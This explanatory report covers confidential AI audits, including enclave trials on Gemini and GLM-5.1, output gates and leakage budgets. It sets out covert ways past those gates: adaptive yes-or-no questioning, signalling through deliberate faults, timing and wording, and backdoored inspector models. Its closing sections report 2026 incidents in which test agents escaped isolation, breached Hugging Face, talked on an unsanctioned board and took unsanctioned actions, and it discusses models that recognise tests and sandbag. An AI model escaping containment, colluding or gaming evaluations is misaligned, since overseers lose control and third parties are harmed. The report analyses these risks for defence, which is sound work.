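*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), a post on Tinfoil's website, describes the results of a trial on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. Tinfoil sells the platform used in the trial, so it has an interest in good results, although the post credits the measurements to Pour Demain.

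Pour Demain's design gives the auditor four kinds of access:

- The auditor can copy *activations*, the numbers that each layer of the model computes while it processes text.
- The auditor can change some of those numbers and watch how the model's behaviour shifts.
- The auditor can see which of the model's specialised parts handle each token.
- The auditor can calculate which parts of a prompt most affected the reply.

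The weights stay in the enclave, and other controls restrict and monitor what the auditor exports. Limited access to activations counts as grey-box access under Charnock and colleagues' definitions.

#### Why the test ran slowly

The model ran 33 to 38 percent slower in confidential mode with the auditor's tool attached. Most of that slowdown came from turning off a common shortcut.

The B200 tests by Asad and Grunseid showed that bundling the processor's commands to the GPU avoids most of the delay from encryption. vLLM, the program that ran the model, normally does this with a feature called CUDA Graphs, which records the sequence of commands once, then replays the recording with a single command per token.

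The auditor's tool, vllm-lens, attaches small pieces of code called hooks to the model's layers to copy out each layer's activations as it runs. But a CUDA Graph replay repeats only the recorded GPU operations, so the hooks don't run. vllm-lens therefore turns CUDA Graphs off, and the processor goes back to sending hundreds of commands per token. Encryption slows each one.

McCann-Sayles and Verma separate the two causes by running the model without the shortcut and without the hooks:

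| Setup | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Graphs on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| CUDA Graphs off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| CUDA Graphs off, with hooks | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Turning off the shortcut accounts for 33 of the 38 percentage points, so the hooks add little. The times in the table seem to come from an unnamed model other than GLM-5.1, because the post lists GLM-5.1's slowdowns separately as 6.7 percent with CUDA Graphs on and 33.4 percent with hooks.

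The slowdown of 33 to 38 percent also leaves out most of the cost of looking inside. It compares two runs that both had the shortcut turned off, and turning it off had already made the model about 3.5 times slower. Compared with an ordinary run with CUDA Graphs on, the confidential run with hooks took nearly five times as long:

$$\frac{2.168}{0.445} \approx 4.9$$

McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the shortcut only for the layers the auditor wants to examine, which should recover some of the lost speed. They have not built this yet.

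The trial shows that auditors can use a standard research tool on a very large model inside an enclave. It provides much less evidence about secrecy, because nobody had a reason to steal the weights. The eight H200 GPUs are also from the same generation as the H100, so the direct links between them were probably unencrypted.

### Does the slowdown matter?

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the joint report on the Gemini trial, puts the overhead of an enclave at less than 5 percent. That figure comes from tests that Nvidia published in 2023, not from the trial. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a much higher overhead. In its tests on an H200, confidential mode reduced the model's speed by 35 to 63 percent and increased the wait between tokens by 35 to 74 percent.

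Both can be right, because the overhead depends on how the model runs. When the GPU handles many long requests together, it calculates for a long time between exchanges with the processor, so the encryption delay is a small share of the total time. The delay takes up much of the total when the GPU handles one short request. *EnclaveX* reports that the overhead shrank as requests became longer and batches larger.

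An institute with 300 fixed questions could send them in large batches, so its overhead would probably be low. Even if confidential mode cut the speed by 63 percent, the worst figure in *EnclaveX*, a one-hour test would take about two hours and 40 minutes. That slowdown would matter little for an occasional audit, but much more to a developer that had to serve all its customers from enclaves, as the link in *Attestable Audits* requires.

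Auditing many versions of a model would cause a different delay. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites Martinez Ibarra and colleagues' finding that switching between models took longer in confidential mode. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, wants outside assessors to examine versions saved during training, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Apollo expects some signs of deception to appear partway through training and disappear before release. To look for these signs in an enclave, assessors would have to load new weights for every version.

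### The first trial with secrets on both sides

In August 2026, Google and its partners announced what they called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a company's proprietary model. The evaluator could not see the weights, and the company could not see the questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, ran the main test. MLCommons, a consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, supplied the questions, and OpenMined supplied PySyft.

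MLCommons had kept a reserve of prompts for its AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had ever processed. They covered chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted a selection of these prompts and sent them to the enclave, and Google sent in Gemini's weights. Gemini answered the prompts inside the enclave. AVERI then decrypted the answers, and its staff graded them.

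The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test, using its own private prompts to try to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google couldn't see either evaluator's prompts or the model's responses to them.

AVERI received the model's full answers, which disclosed much more than a single score would have. This was a small risk for Google, since any customer can read Gemini's answers. The risk would be much greater in the biology case, where a helpful-only model might write out the steps that the institute wants to keep secret.

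The public learned even less about the model than Google did. According to MINT Research's summary of AVERI's own report on the pilot, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with mostly qualitative findings and a few numbers. Nobody published a safety score. AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from leading AI companies, but it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

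The hardware may also have revealed an upper limit on the size of the model's weights. The machine had a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, so if the whole model ran on that chip, its weights must take up less than that. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers can regard even the size of the weights as highly sensitive. Google evidently accepted this disclosure for a small model, but it might not for a larger one.

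#### Approving code that nobody may read

Two parties can safely share an enclave if both have read everything that will run in it. But Google's code for running Gemini contains trade secrets, and an evaluator may want to hide its grading method.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. Any program can be broken down into operations too basic to be secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. The parties agree on a list of permitted operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. An OpenMined tool called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden parts use only operations on the list. AVERI would not know how Google had combined the operations, but it would know that the code could not send AVERI's prompts to Google.

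The trial did not achieve this. Gemini's code uses Google's own operations as well as open-source ones, and the team decided that replacing Google's would take too much engineering. As a result, nobody outside Google could inspect some of the code that ran or check it against the list. AVERI knew this and agreed to go ahead.

### When the audited company also runs the cloud

In the trial, Google owned the model, wrote the hidden code, ran the cloud and built the enclave's operating system. Its services also signed and verified the attestation. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This claim is stronger than the technical report supports.

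The trial still has some value even though Google operated the cloud, because the enclave should have stopped an engineer with ordinary administrator access from reading the prompts. This protects well against accidents, such as a server logging the prompts and a training team later collecting the logs without knowing what they contain. Trask and colleagues consider accidental contamination a serious problem that contracts and no-logging promises may not solve.

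The trial offers weaker protection against a company that is determined to cheat, for four reasons:

- **Hidden code.** Attestation can show that Google's code is the version the parties agreed on. It can't show that the parts AVERI couldn't inspect keep the prompts secret.
- **The operating system.** Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so AVERI could not compile the system itself and check that it got the same hash.
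- **The attestation check.** In Trask and colleagues' design, each participant checks the chip makers' signatures for itself. In the trial, the participants relied on Google's services for this.
- **Physical access.** Google runs the data centres that house its cloud.

Trask and colleagues are too optimistic when they argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. TEE.fail had already shown that physical access was enough to break TDX, which protected the main processor in the Gemini trial. There is no sign that Google tried such an attack, and a company would risk a lot to steal safety prompts. But AVERI was relying on Google's incentives and reputation as well as on the chip.

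The parties could fix some of this fairly easily. They could use another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did, and AVERI could check the chip makers' signatures directly. The developer might object to using another company's cloud, since it would have to send its weights to a data centre that a competitor may own. The hidden code is a harder problem, because someone has to rewrite it or find an inspector both sides trust to read it.

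### What the trials leave untested

#### A current flagship model

AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about a year after its release. Google calls the model "frontier class", but described it at release as the fastest and cheapest in the 2.5 family.

The largest models don't fit in the enclaves used so far. Eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of combined memory, which was enough for GLM-5.1. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that current confidential computing is generally unsuitable for leading models whose weights take up several terabytes. Such a model needs many machines that act as one protected system, which Trask and colleagues describe as their next milestone. After the 2024 trial, OpenMined and its partners warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a large cluster could reveal information about the model.

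#### A model that acts

In the published tests, a model received prompts and produced text. Evaluators increasingly want to test agents, which use tools, run code and work on a task over many steps. An agent normally needs a computer and often a network, but an enclave that protects secrets has to restrict outside connections. The parties would have to build a realistic simulated network inside the enclave and agree on all of its code.

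Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help with dangerous agents. They suggest that if a model tampered with its own weights or its sandbox, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But by their own explanation of attestation, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, so a later change would not affect that hash. Another program would have to keep checking the software while the agent ran, and the agent might attack that program too. OpenAI and METR have both published accounts of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

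#### A participant who cheats

Everyone in these trials wanted them to succeed, so no developer tried to submit a weaker model and no evaluator tried to smuggle out weights. The Gemini report does not describe any check that the weights in the enclave matched those that customers use. Schnabl and colleagues had built such a check a year earlier, but only for a public model, so no trial has yet used one when both the developer and the evaluator had real secrets to protect.

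An evaluator could add a few invented facts to its prompts and check whether later models can reproduce them. This would take months and would detect cheating only if the prompts had ended up in training data.

#### An attack by outsiders

The accounts of the OpenMined, Tinfoil and Google trials do not report any attempt by an independent team to break in. Nearly everything known about the results also comes from the participants. Half of the Gemini report's 30 authors have a Google affiliation, including the lead author, Andrew Trask, who is also affiliated with OpenMined. The report openly describes the main weaknesses, which makes it more credible, but outsiders would be better placed to find flaws that the system's builders overlooked.

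#### The cost in people's time

Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review, rather than computing overhead, are now the main obstacle to these evaluations. They do not say how many weeks or staff this work took for Gemini, which an auditor would need to know to judge whether the method could fit into the week or less that evaluators sometimes get before a release. In both OpenMined trials, participants wanted an indicator like the padlock in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without making people check the certificates. Such an indicator could simplify the attestation check, but lawyers would still have to negotiate the contract.

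### Government plans

The US government may run some of the next trials. In March 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two organizations will use PySyft and later software to evaluate AI systems while keeping models, data or benchmarks confidential. The work is meant to inform voluntary standards. The announcement gives no trial dates and names no participating developer.

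The centre, which has since changed its name, has a separate agreement with the company Scale AI, announced in February 2025. The partners have since published their first benchmark, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that it was important to use questions that models had never seen, which double-blind tests are meant to ensure.

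NIST is also trying a simpler approach. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme in which data owners submit tests, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests on the models. NIST promises that no model will train on the test data, but participants have to trust it to keep that promise, just as AVERI had to trust Google with the code AVERI couldn't read.

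## How is the output limited, and how much can it still reveal?

In the Gemini trial, AVERI received every answer the model wrote. Neither a sealed room nor an enclave protects secrets contained in a result that the parties want released. Duddu and He (2026) point out in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* that a language model inside an enclave can still repeat confidential inputs in its output. Designers therefore add *information gating*, meaning any mechanism that checks or restricts what leaves the environment, so that only the agreed disclosure gets out.

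### A plan that both sides sign

The two sides must agree on a precise limit before anything can enforce it. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth to each other. They agree on a model, a prompt that asks which of two numbers is bigger, and inputs that must be 32-bit whole numbers. They also agree that the only permitted outputs are "first" and "second".

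Cryptographers solved this puzzle in the 1980s without AI. Shumailov and colleagues want to use models for questions that nobody can write as a formula, such as whether a customer's request looks like part of a fraud. They acknowledge that the guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography, because the parties rely on the model being competent and the environment working as designed. They also require the model to keep no memory between runs, because otherwise one customer's secret could appear in an answer about another. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have no built-in way to ensure this, so operators may have to switch the machine off and on between jobs.

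The auditor-in-a-box, an open-source prototype from 2026, turns this kind of agreement into a *plan*, a chart of every input, processing step and output. Each step is either code or a prompt for a named model whose weights are public. Both sides sign every step and their order, and an enclave then runs exactly what they signed.

One example plan involves an AI company that wants to search a customer's chats for signs of dangerous use. The customer will allow that but doesn't want the company to search for anything else, such as political opinions. The plan works like this:

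1. A filter compares the company's search instruction with a published monitoring policy, and stops the run if the instruction goes beyond the policy.
2. A model applies the approved instruction to the chats.
3. An ordinary program scans the result for personal details and blocks it if it describes too few people.
4. A last check compares the result with the policy. The company sees the result only if it passes.

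The filter checks the company's instruction, so the customer doesn't have to read it. This also helps the company, because a customer who knew exactly what the model was looking for could avoid it.

Agreeing on a prompt's wording is harder than signing it, because the parties have to predict how the prompt will behave on chats that one of them has never seen. For example, a prompt that flags "anything related to weapons" might flag a novelist's chats as well as a terrorist's. The parties could first test the wording on invented chats, much as OpenMined's participants wrote their test program with fake data. The prototype runs its example plans from start to finish, but it is still a basic demonstration.

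### Filters after the model

A signed prompt doesn't guarantee a predictable answer. For example, the model may follow instructions hidden in a document instead of the plan. It is safest to put a simple, predictable program between the model and the environment's output channel.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a strict limit on output. An AI agent in an enclave reads a company's private files, such as its source code, and answers questions from an outside party. The agent can search the files many times before it answers, but a fixed filter only lets it answer "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". If a malicious question tricked the agent into printing the source code, the filter would block that output.

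The filter also requires lower case, because a program that could vary the capitals could write "true" in 16 ways and use the variation to send four extra bits. For the same reason, an agreed format should fix the number of decimal places, the order of any items and the spacing.

A filter that permits only listed outputs is much stronger than one that looks for forbidden ones. The auditor-in-a-box looks for personal details by searching for set patterns of characters, so it could catch an email address but miss the same address spelled out in words.

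A short list of outputs isn't practical when the answer has to be free text. Duddu and He give the example of a doctor asking about a confidential patient record. They train the model to resist requests to repeat secrets word for word, and a second component rewrites any answer that seems to paraphrase a secret. They report negligible leakage, even against attackers who know how the defence works. That could make the method good enough for many private records, but their tests cover only the attacks they tried and don't set an upper limit on what a better attack could extract.

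#### How much can four words tell an auditor?

Rowstron tested the four-word system on 21 computer science projects with published papers and code, treating the code as private. The outside party was another AI agent. It had the paper and broke broad questions (such as whether the code did what the paper described) into small true-or-false ones.

The outside agent usually concluded that the code matched its paper, and its few other verdicts seemed correct when a person checked them. Rowstron then gave it the wrong paper in all 21 cases, and it concluded every time that the code did not match. It also found that the draft paper for Rowstron's own project described a limit on questions that the software didn't yet implement.

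These results are encouraging evidence that one-word answers can be useful, but weaker evidence that the files stay secret. Rowstron only simulated the enclave, and the inspecting agent sent what it read to a commercial model over the internet. The filter limited what the questioner could learn, but the company running the model could have seen parts of the files. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise and expects AI companies to offer their best models inside enclaves soon.

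### Releasing statistics about many people

Some audits need numbers, such as how many customers asked a model about a certain toxin, instead of verdicts. Statistical agencies have a similar problem when they let outside researchers study confidential records in secure data centres. The researchers can't take any results away until trained staff have checked them. A common rule blocks any figure that covers fewer than about ten people, because a reader might recognise them.

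AI companies already use grouping in their own monitoring. Cankaya mentions Anthropic's Clio system, which analyses how customers use the company's models but shows staff only high-level summaries.

A minimum group size doesn't stop an auditor from learning about a single customer by subtraction. Suppose an auditor asks how many of a company's 10,000 customers asked about the toxin, and the answer is 412. The auditor then repeats the query without one pharmaceutical firm, and the answer is 411. Both groups are large, but the difference shows that the firm asked about the toxin. The environment could block any query nearly identical to an earlier one, but an auditor could still spread the difference over many queries that look unrelated.

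#### Adding noise

Random noise is a more reliable defence, and *differential privacy* is a precise way to measure how much protection it gives. Take any two sets of records, $D$ and $D'$, that differ only in one customer's data. A program $M$ is differentially private at level $\varepsilon$ if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, every output is almost equally likely with or without the firm's data, so the output reveals very little about the firm. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, including its data can make an output at most about 11 percent more likely.

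For a count of customers, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about $1.4/\varepsilon$, which is 14 customers in this case. The auditor might get 405 from the first query and 423 from the second. The auditor can learn almost nothing about the firm from the difference, but can correctly conclude from either answer that about 4 percent of customers asked about the toxin.

Noise averages out if the auditor can keep repeating the question. After 10,000 tries with fresh noise, the standard deviation of the average falls to 0.14, which is small enough to expose the firm. The values of $\varepsilon$ add up across queries, so the parties have to set a limit on the total and stop answering when the auditor reaches it.

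Differential privacy works well for customer statistics but poorly for finding violations, because it hides the effect of any single record, and the auditor might be looking for a single record, such as one forbidden training run. It also doesn't hide facts about the whole data centre, such as whether most of the centre's work is military.

#### Asking a person to check

A human checker can catch problems that no rule anticipated. In OpenMined's basic workflow, the data owner does the checking. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 trial with the video platform Dailymotion. Outside researchers wanted to know whether its recommendation algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. They wrote their code using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed both the question and the code before running the code on the real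 data. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

Dailymotion could have refused, though, and it knew what the researchers suspected. Beers and Toner suggest that the law could make companies accept important research they would prefer to decline. Companies would still learn what the researchers suspected, so an auditor with secret questions would need a neutral checker, like the staff of a research data centre.

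Human checking is also slow. It could work for a single evaluation of a new model, but nobody could review thousands of results a day. A person would probably miss a message hidden in the last few digits of a number, so the agreed format should round numbers first.

### How many bits can leave?

The parties can calculate an upper limit on leakage through the official result without trusting the model at all, as long as the filter works. If a result can take $N$ different values, one run can carry at most $\log_2 N$ bits. Over $k$ runs,

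$$\text{leakage} \le k \log_2 N$$

This limit holds even if a malicious program chooses every result to reveal as much as possible. Honest results usually reveal less. If the auditor is already 99 percent sure that a model will pass a test, the result provides only about 0.08 bits of information on average.

Suppose the institute expands its biology test to 1,000 questions. The developer's model has 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each, or 560 billion bits in total. The format of the result makes a huge difference to how quickly a thief could get all of them out:

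| What the environment releases | Most it can carry per run | Runs needed to carry out the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the score is above an agreed threshold | 1 bit | 560 billion |
| The total score | About 10 bits | About 56 billion |
| A pass or fail for each question | 1,000 bits | 560 million |
| Full answers of 500 tokens each | About 8 million bits | About 70,000 |

The total score can take 1,001 values, from 0 to 1,000, and $\log_2 1001$ is just under 10. The figure for full answers assumes that the model chooses from about 65,000 possible tokens, so each token can carry up to 16 bits:

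$$1{,}000 \times 500 \times 16 = 8{,}000{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

Stealing the weights through test results would take more than 190 years at one test a day, even if the tests returned full answers.

#### Small secrets

Limiting the number of questions protects a large model's weights better than it protects much smaller secrets. Rowstron calculates that an answer with four possible values, including "error", carries at most 2 bits, so a limit of 40 questions caps leakage at about 80 bits per session. Counting "error" is sensible because a failed run can also convey information. Rowstron argues that this cap makes it infeasible to reconstruct a model's weights or a 256-bit encryption key. That is clearly right for a large model's weights, but the cap applies to each session, and four sessions could carry 320 bits, which is more than enough for the key.

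Even one session could reveal something valuable. Suppose the secret part of a developer's training method comes down to ten settings, and a rival can already narrow each one to 100 plausible values. The complete set contains only about 66 bits:

$$10 \times \log_2 100 \approx 66$$

Rowstron's limit also leaves out the log of the agent's reasoning, which the questioner receives at the end of a session. The log is encrypted so that only the audited party can read it, but its length could still reveal something about the files. A stricter design would give the log only to the audited party and send the questioner a fixed-length hash.

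The parties therefore need a *leakage budget*, the maximum number of bits they will accept leaking over a given period, which must cover all sessions and files. Nobody has settled how large it should be. Cankaya, who worries about leaks of even fewer than ten bits, lists the budget for failures and retries as an open question.

If the environment in Cankaya's own design releases a one-bit verdict for each of 11,000 checks a day, the formula allows 11,000 bits of leakage a day. Up to that much could escape if the comparison between clusters failed. When the comparison works, it stops the auditor's cluster from encoding a message in its verdicts.

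### Why one bit can be too many

The number of bits in an output doesn't measure how much each bit matters. For example, an auditor might ask whether a data centre's records mention a secret military programme. The answer takes one bit, but a rival state might value it more than a thousand results from a maths test. So the parties need to restrict the questions an auditor can ask as well as the answers.

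Rowstron suggests that the audited party could approve each question before the agent answers it, but this would reveal the auditor's suspicions. The first filter in the auditor-in-a-box avoids that by comparing each question with a published policy inside the enclave. But this comparison usually requires a language model, which might approve a carefully worded question that violates the policy.

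An old definition from computer security helps to explain why no gate can remove this problem. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined *noninterference*, which means that nothing one group of users does can affect what another group sees. For a program with a secret input $h$ and a public input $l$, this requires

$$\text{out}(h, l) = \text{out}(h', l) \quad \text{for all } h \text{ and } h'$$

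Under this standard, changing the secret never changes the output. An audit that met it would leak nothing, but it would also be useless, because the auditor would get the same result whether the audited party had kept the rules or broken them.

An audit has to relax the rule by allowing one agreed fact to affect the output. Let $f(h)$ be that fact, such as the model's total score. The program then has to satisfy

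$$f(h) = f(h') \implies \text{out}(h, l) = \text{out}(h', l)$$

Under this rule, two models that both score 612 must produce exactly the same output. A program that added an extra space after one model's score would break the rule, even if both scores were correct. Reviewers can check a program against this clear standard, and software can sometimes prove that a simple program meets it. But meeting the standard doesn't mean $f$ is safe to reveal. If the parties agree to a question about the military programme, a program that outputs only the true answer meets the standard.

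### Getting round the gate

#### Choosing each question from the last answer

An auditor who sees each answer before asking the next question can halve the remaining possibilities with every yes-or-no question, so 20 questions are enough to pick out one item from a million. In Rowstron's more direct example, the questioner asks whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then asks about the second bit, and so on.

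The main defence is to limit the number of questions. The limit has to carry over from one session to the next, or an auditor could finish the search later. It also has to apply jointly to auditors who might share their answers, such as the agencies of allied states.

A tight limit can also cut off an honest audit. Rowstron's 21 audits took between 23 and 54 questions each, and seven took more than 40. The parties could instead fix the list of questions beforehand, which would stop this kind of search. But the outside agent in Rowstron's test depended on follow-up questions to work out what the code did.

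A developer could use a similar trick against the institute by submitting a program disguised as a model. The program would deliberately get some answers wrong so that its total score encodes part of the questions' text. Each run could leak up to 10 bits of the secret test. Allowing only one run with one committed model would keep the leak very small, and the institute could also withhold the exact score.

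#### Hiding a message in a permitted answer

Whoever trained the model that inspects the records could have taught it to report a violation whenever the files mention a certain technique. The audited party might get the false report overturned on appeal, but the auditor would already know that the files mention the technique.

Comparing the clusters' results wouldn't catch this if they all ran the same model, because each would run it correctly and produce the same false alarm. The environment could instead run several models from different developers and release the majority verdict, so a saboteur would have to corrupt most of them. Using models with public weights would let both sides look for hidden behaviour, although they might never find the trigger. But as Shumailov and colleagues note, attackers can also practise on a public model in private until they find inputs that fool it.

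The parties can also combine a model's verdicts to reduce how much data it could send if it were dishonest. If the environment releases only the number of violations among 11,000 checks, the result can carry about 13 bits instead of 11,000. The auditor would then have to ask separately which records caused the violations. Combining verdicts doesn't help when the disclosure includes a model's full replies. Their choice of words can hide data unless the environment replays them exactly or uses a statistical check like the one Rinberg and colleagues tested.

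#### Failing on purpose

When a malicious cluster fails on purpose to send a signal, Cankaya counts one bit for each fault. That is the right count for a single check, but it is too low for a series of checks, because the choice of which check fails can also carry information. The auditor's cluster could turn part of a secret into a number between 1 and 1,000 and then fail on the check with that number. That single fault would carry about 10 bits. If the parties tolerate up to three faults in 1,000 checks, the cluster can send about 27 bits:

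$$\log_2 \left[ 1 + \binom{1000}{1} + \binom{1000}{2} + \binom{1000}{3} \right] \approx 27.3$$

An allowance of three faults sounds tiny, but it permits more leakage than the single-digit number of bits that worries Cankaya.

The parties could shrink this channel by hiding which check failed. The environment could repeat any failed check on spare machines and release one result for the whole batch. If the auditor learned only the number of faults, from zero to three, that number would carry at most 2 bits. The environment could keep a sealed record of each fault for both sides to open if they suspected sabotage. This would slow the investigation of accidental faults, but the delay seems reasonable between rival states.

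The batch should also come out at a fixed time, because a cluster could send a message by delaying its answer. Rowstron suggests having every answer take the same time, such as 20 minutes, but hasn't built this. At 20 minutes each, 40 questions would take more than 13 hours, whereas Rowstron's actual audits, with roughly as many questions, took between 20 and 85 minutes.

### What auditors lose

Strict gates work best when the auditor already knows what to ask. They make it harder to find problems that nobody expected.

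Bucknall and colleagues note that auditors who can ask only whether a training dataset contains a particular item may be able to find a copyright violation, but will struggle to explore the dataset for harmful material. They also mention an impressive-looking demonstration in which GPT-4 drew a unicorn using TikZ, a tool that makes pictures from written commands. The model may have seen similar drawings in training, because people had posted a collection of TikZ animals online. An auditor could check for such drawings with one yes-or-no question, but only after thinking to ask it. An auditor who could browse the data might come across them by chance.

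Rowstron's test shows how narrow answers can mislead even when the auditor asks sensible questions. In one project, StreamBox, the outside agent correctly concluded that the code did not do what the paper described. But in a separate investigation, it concluded that the code seemed complete and tested. Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the source files, found that they were empty shells. The restricted system started each question from scratch, while the coding tool could use what it had learned from one question to answer the next.

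In another project, the outside agent's report named the wrong main programming language. The agent had received only one-word answers, so it had to fill in the details itself. The coding tool disagreed with 11 of the 105 conclusions, all on the more subjective questions about quality, testing and cryptography. There could be more mistakes than this, because the tool had already received the other system's conclusions and both relied on Gemini models.

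One compromise is to let a person explore first and then automate the checks they choose. An auditor could work inside the company for a few weeks with broad access, decide which questions matter, and write them into a signed plan that releases one bit a week. The auditor would have to return regularly to look for new problems and make sure the plan still covered the company's real systems. A company might accept this from an auditor it trusts, but a state probably wouldn't give a rival's auditors the same access, so they would have to work out the right questions from outside.

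## What can escape by other routes?

A strict limit on the official result does little good if information can leave another way. In the failures that came to light in 2026, the systems under test had a usable path to the internet. Information might also leave by less obvious routes, such as radio signals from a memory chip or vibrations in a cooling pipe.

### When the isolation isn't there

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and a research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible. OpenAI's earlier notice about the incident (2026) explained that the test environment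 gave the models no direct internet access, and that they got out through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software.

The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describe what they learned during six days at OpenAI. One of their main findings was that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board (METR, 2026).

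OpenAI had some warning before the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

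In a hacking test the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents open internet access because a human attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and no agent broke out of its sandbox. Nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself, but general security monitoring caught the activity on 28 July, three days after it began. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

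Hexnode, a software company, describes another OpenAI case, in which a misconfigured test let a model attack a real website with the same name as a fictional target. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI could resume most of its testing by 1 October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests.

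All of these were tests of what models can do, not confidential audits, and none took place in an air-gapped room. They still show why an auditor should be careful with claims of isolation. "No direct internet access" was an accurate description of OpenAI's test environment, but it covered only one route. An auditor also needs to know which other systems the machines can reach, and what those systems can reach. A physical air gap makes this easier to check because inspectors can follow the cables.

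Some security specialists think the OpenAI incident is weak evidence about sandboxes in general. In TechTarget's *What CISOs should take from the Hugging Face-OpenAI incident*, consultant Jen Waltz argues that the sandbox worked and the environment around it failed. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance calls it "a sandbox with a hole" and says that nobody seems to have been monitoring the system, though the alert in June suggests that monitoring existed and people misjudged what it showed. Their advice to keep using sandboxes and fix the surrounding security is sensible, but a leak of secret questions would harm an audit whichever layer had failed.

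The incidents add a third possible adversary to a confidential audit, the agent under test. The designs described so far protect the auditor and the audited party from each other, but the agent could reach both sides' secrets and work against both. Newer models are also better at this kind of attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while an older model failed every time. The models had their safeguards turned off and faced no human defenders. A mistake in the router's settings also gave them an easier start than AISI intended, even though a security company had helped build the network and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had helped review its design.

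*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Its recommended precautions include practising emergency shutdowns. In an audit, a shutdown would also have to protect any secrets on the machines.

### What a model can learn about its testers

Information can also leak into an environment. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, published in April 2026, describes an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Researchers put the agent in a sandbox whose only outside network access was a relay to language models, and asked it to find out how and why it had been deployed.

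The agent identified AISI from domain names in the network settings and worked out an employee's full name from a username. It also found a list of more than a thousand fine-tuned models and used their names to piece together a timeline of AISI's research. The researchers tried to remove the clues after each round, but the agent repeatedly found the same information elsewhere.

An auditor might want to hide this kind of information, since a list of past tests hints at what the auditor suspects. The developer would learn it only if the agent could get a message out. But a model that recognises its tester can spoil the audit without sending anything, by behaving better than usual or deliberately underperforming. A dishonest developer could train a model to do this, much as Volkswagen did with its cars. AISI warns that removing every detail may not help, because an unusually empty environment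 also suggests a test.

*Side-channels*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that it is much easier to keep information out of a computation than to keep it in. A running computer constantly affects its surroundings, and someone nearby may be able to infer what it is doing by measuring those effects. But a program that always gives the same output for the same inputs receives no information beyond what those inputs contain. To achieve this, operators would have to deny the program a clock, a network connection and any source of randomness.

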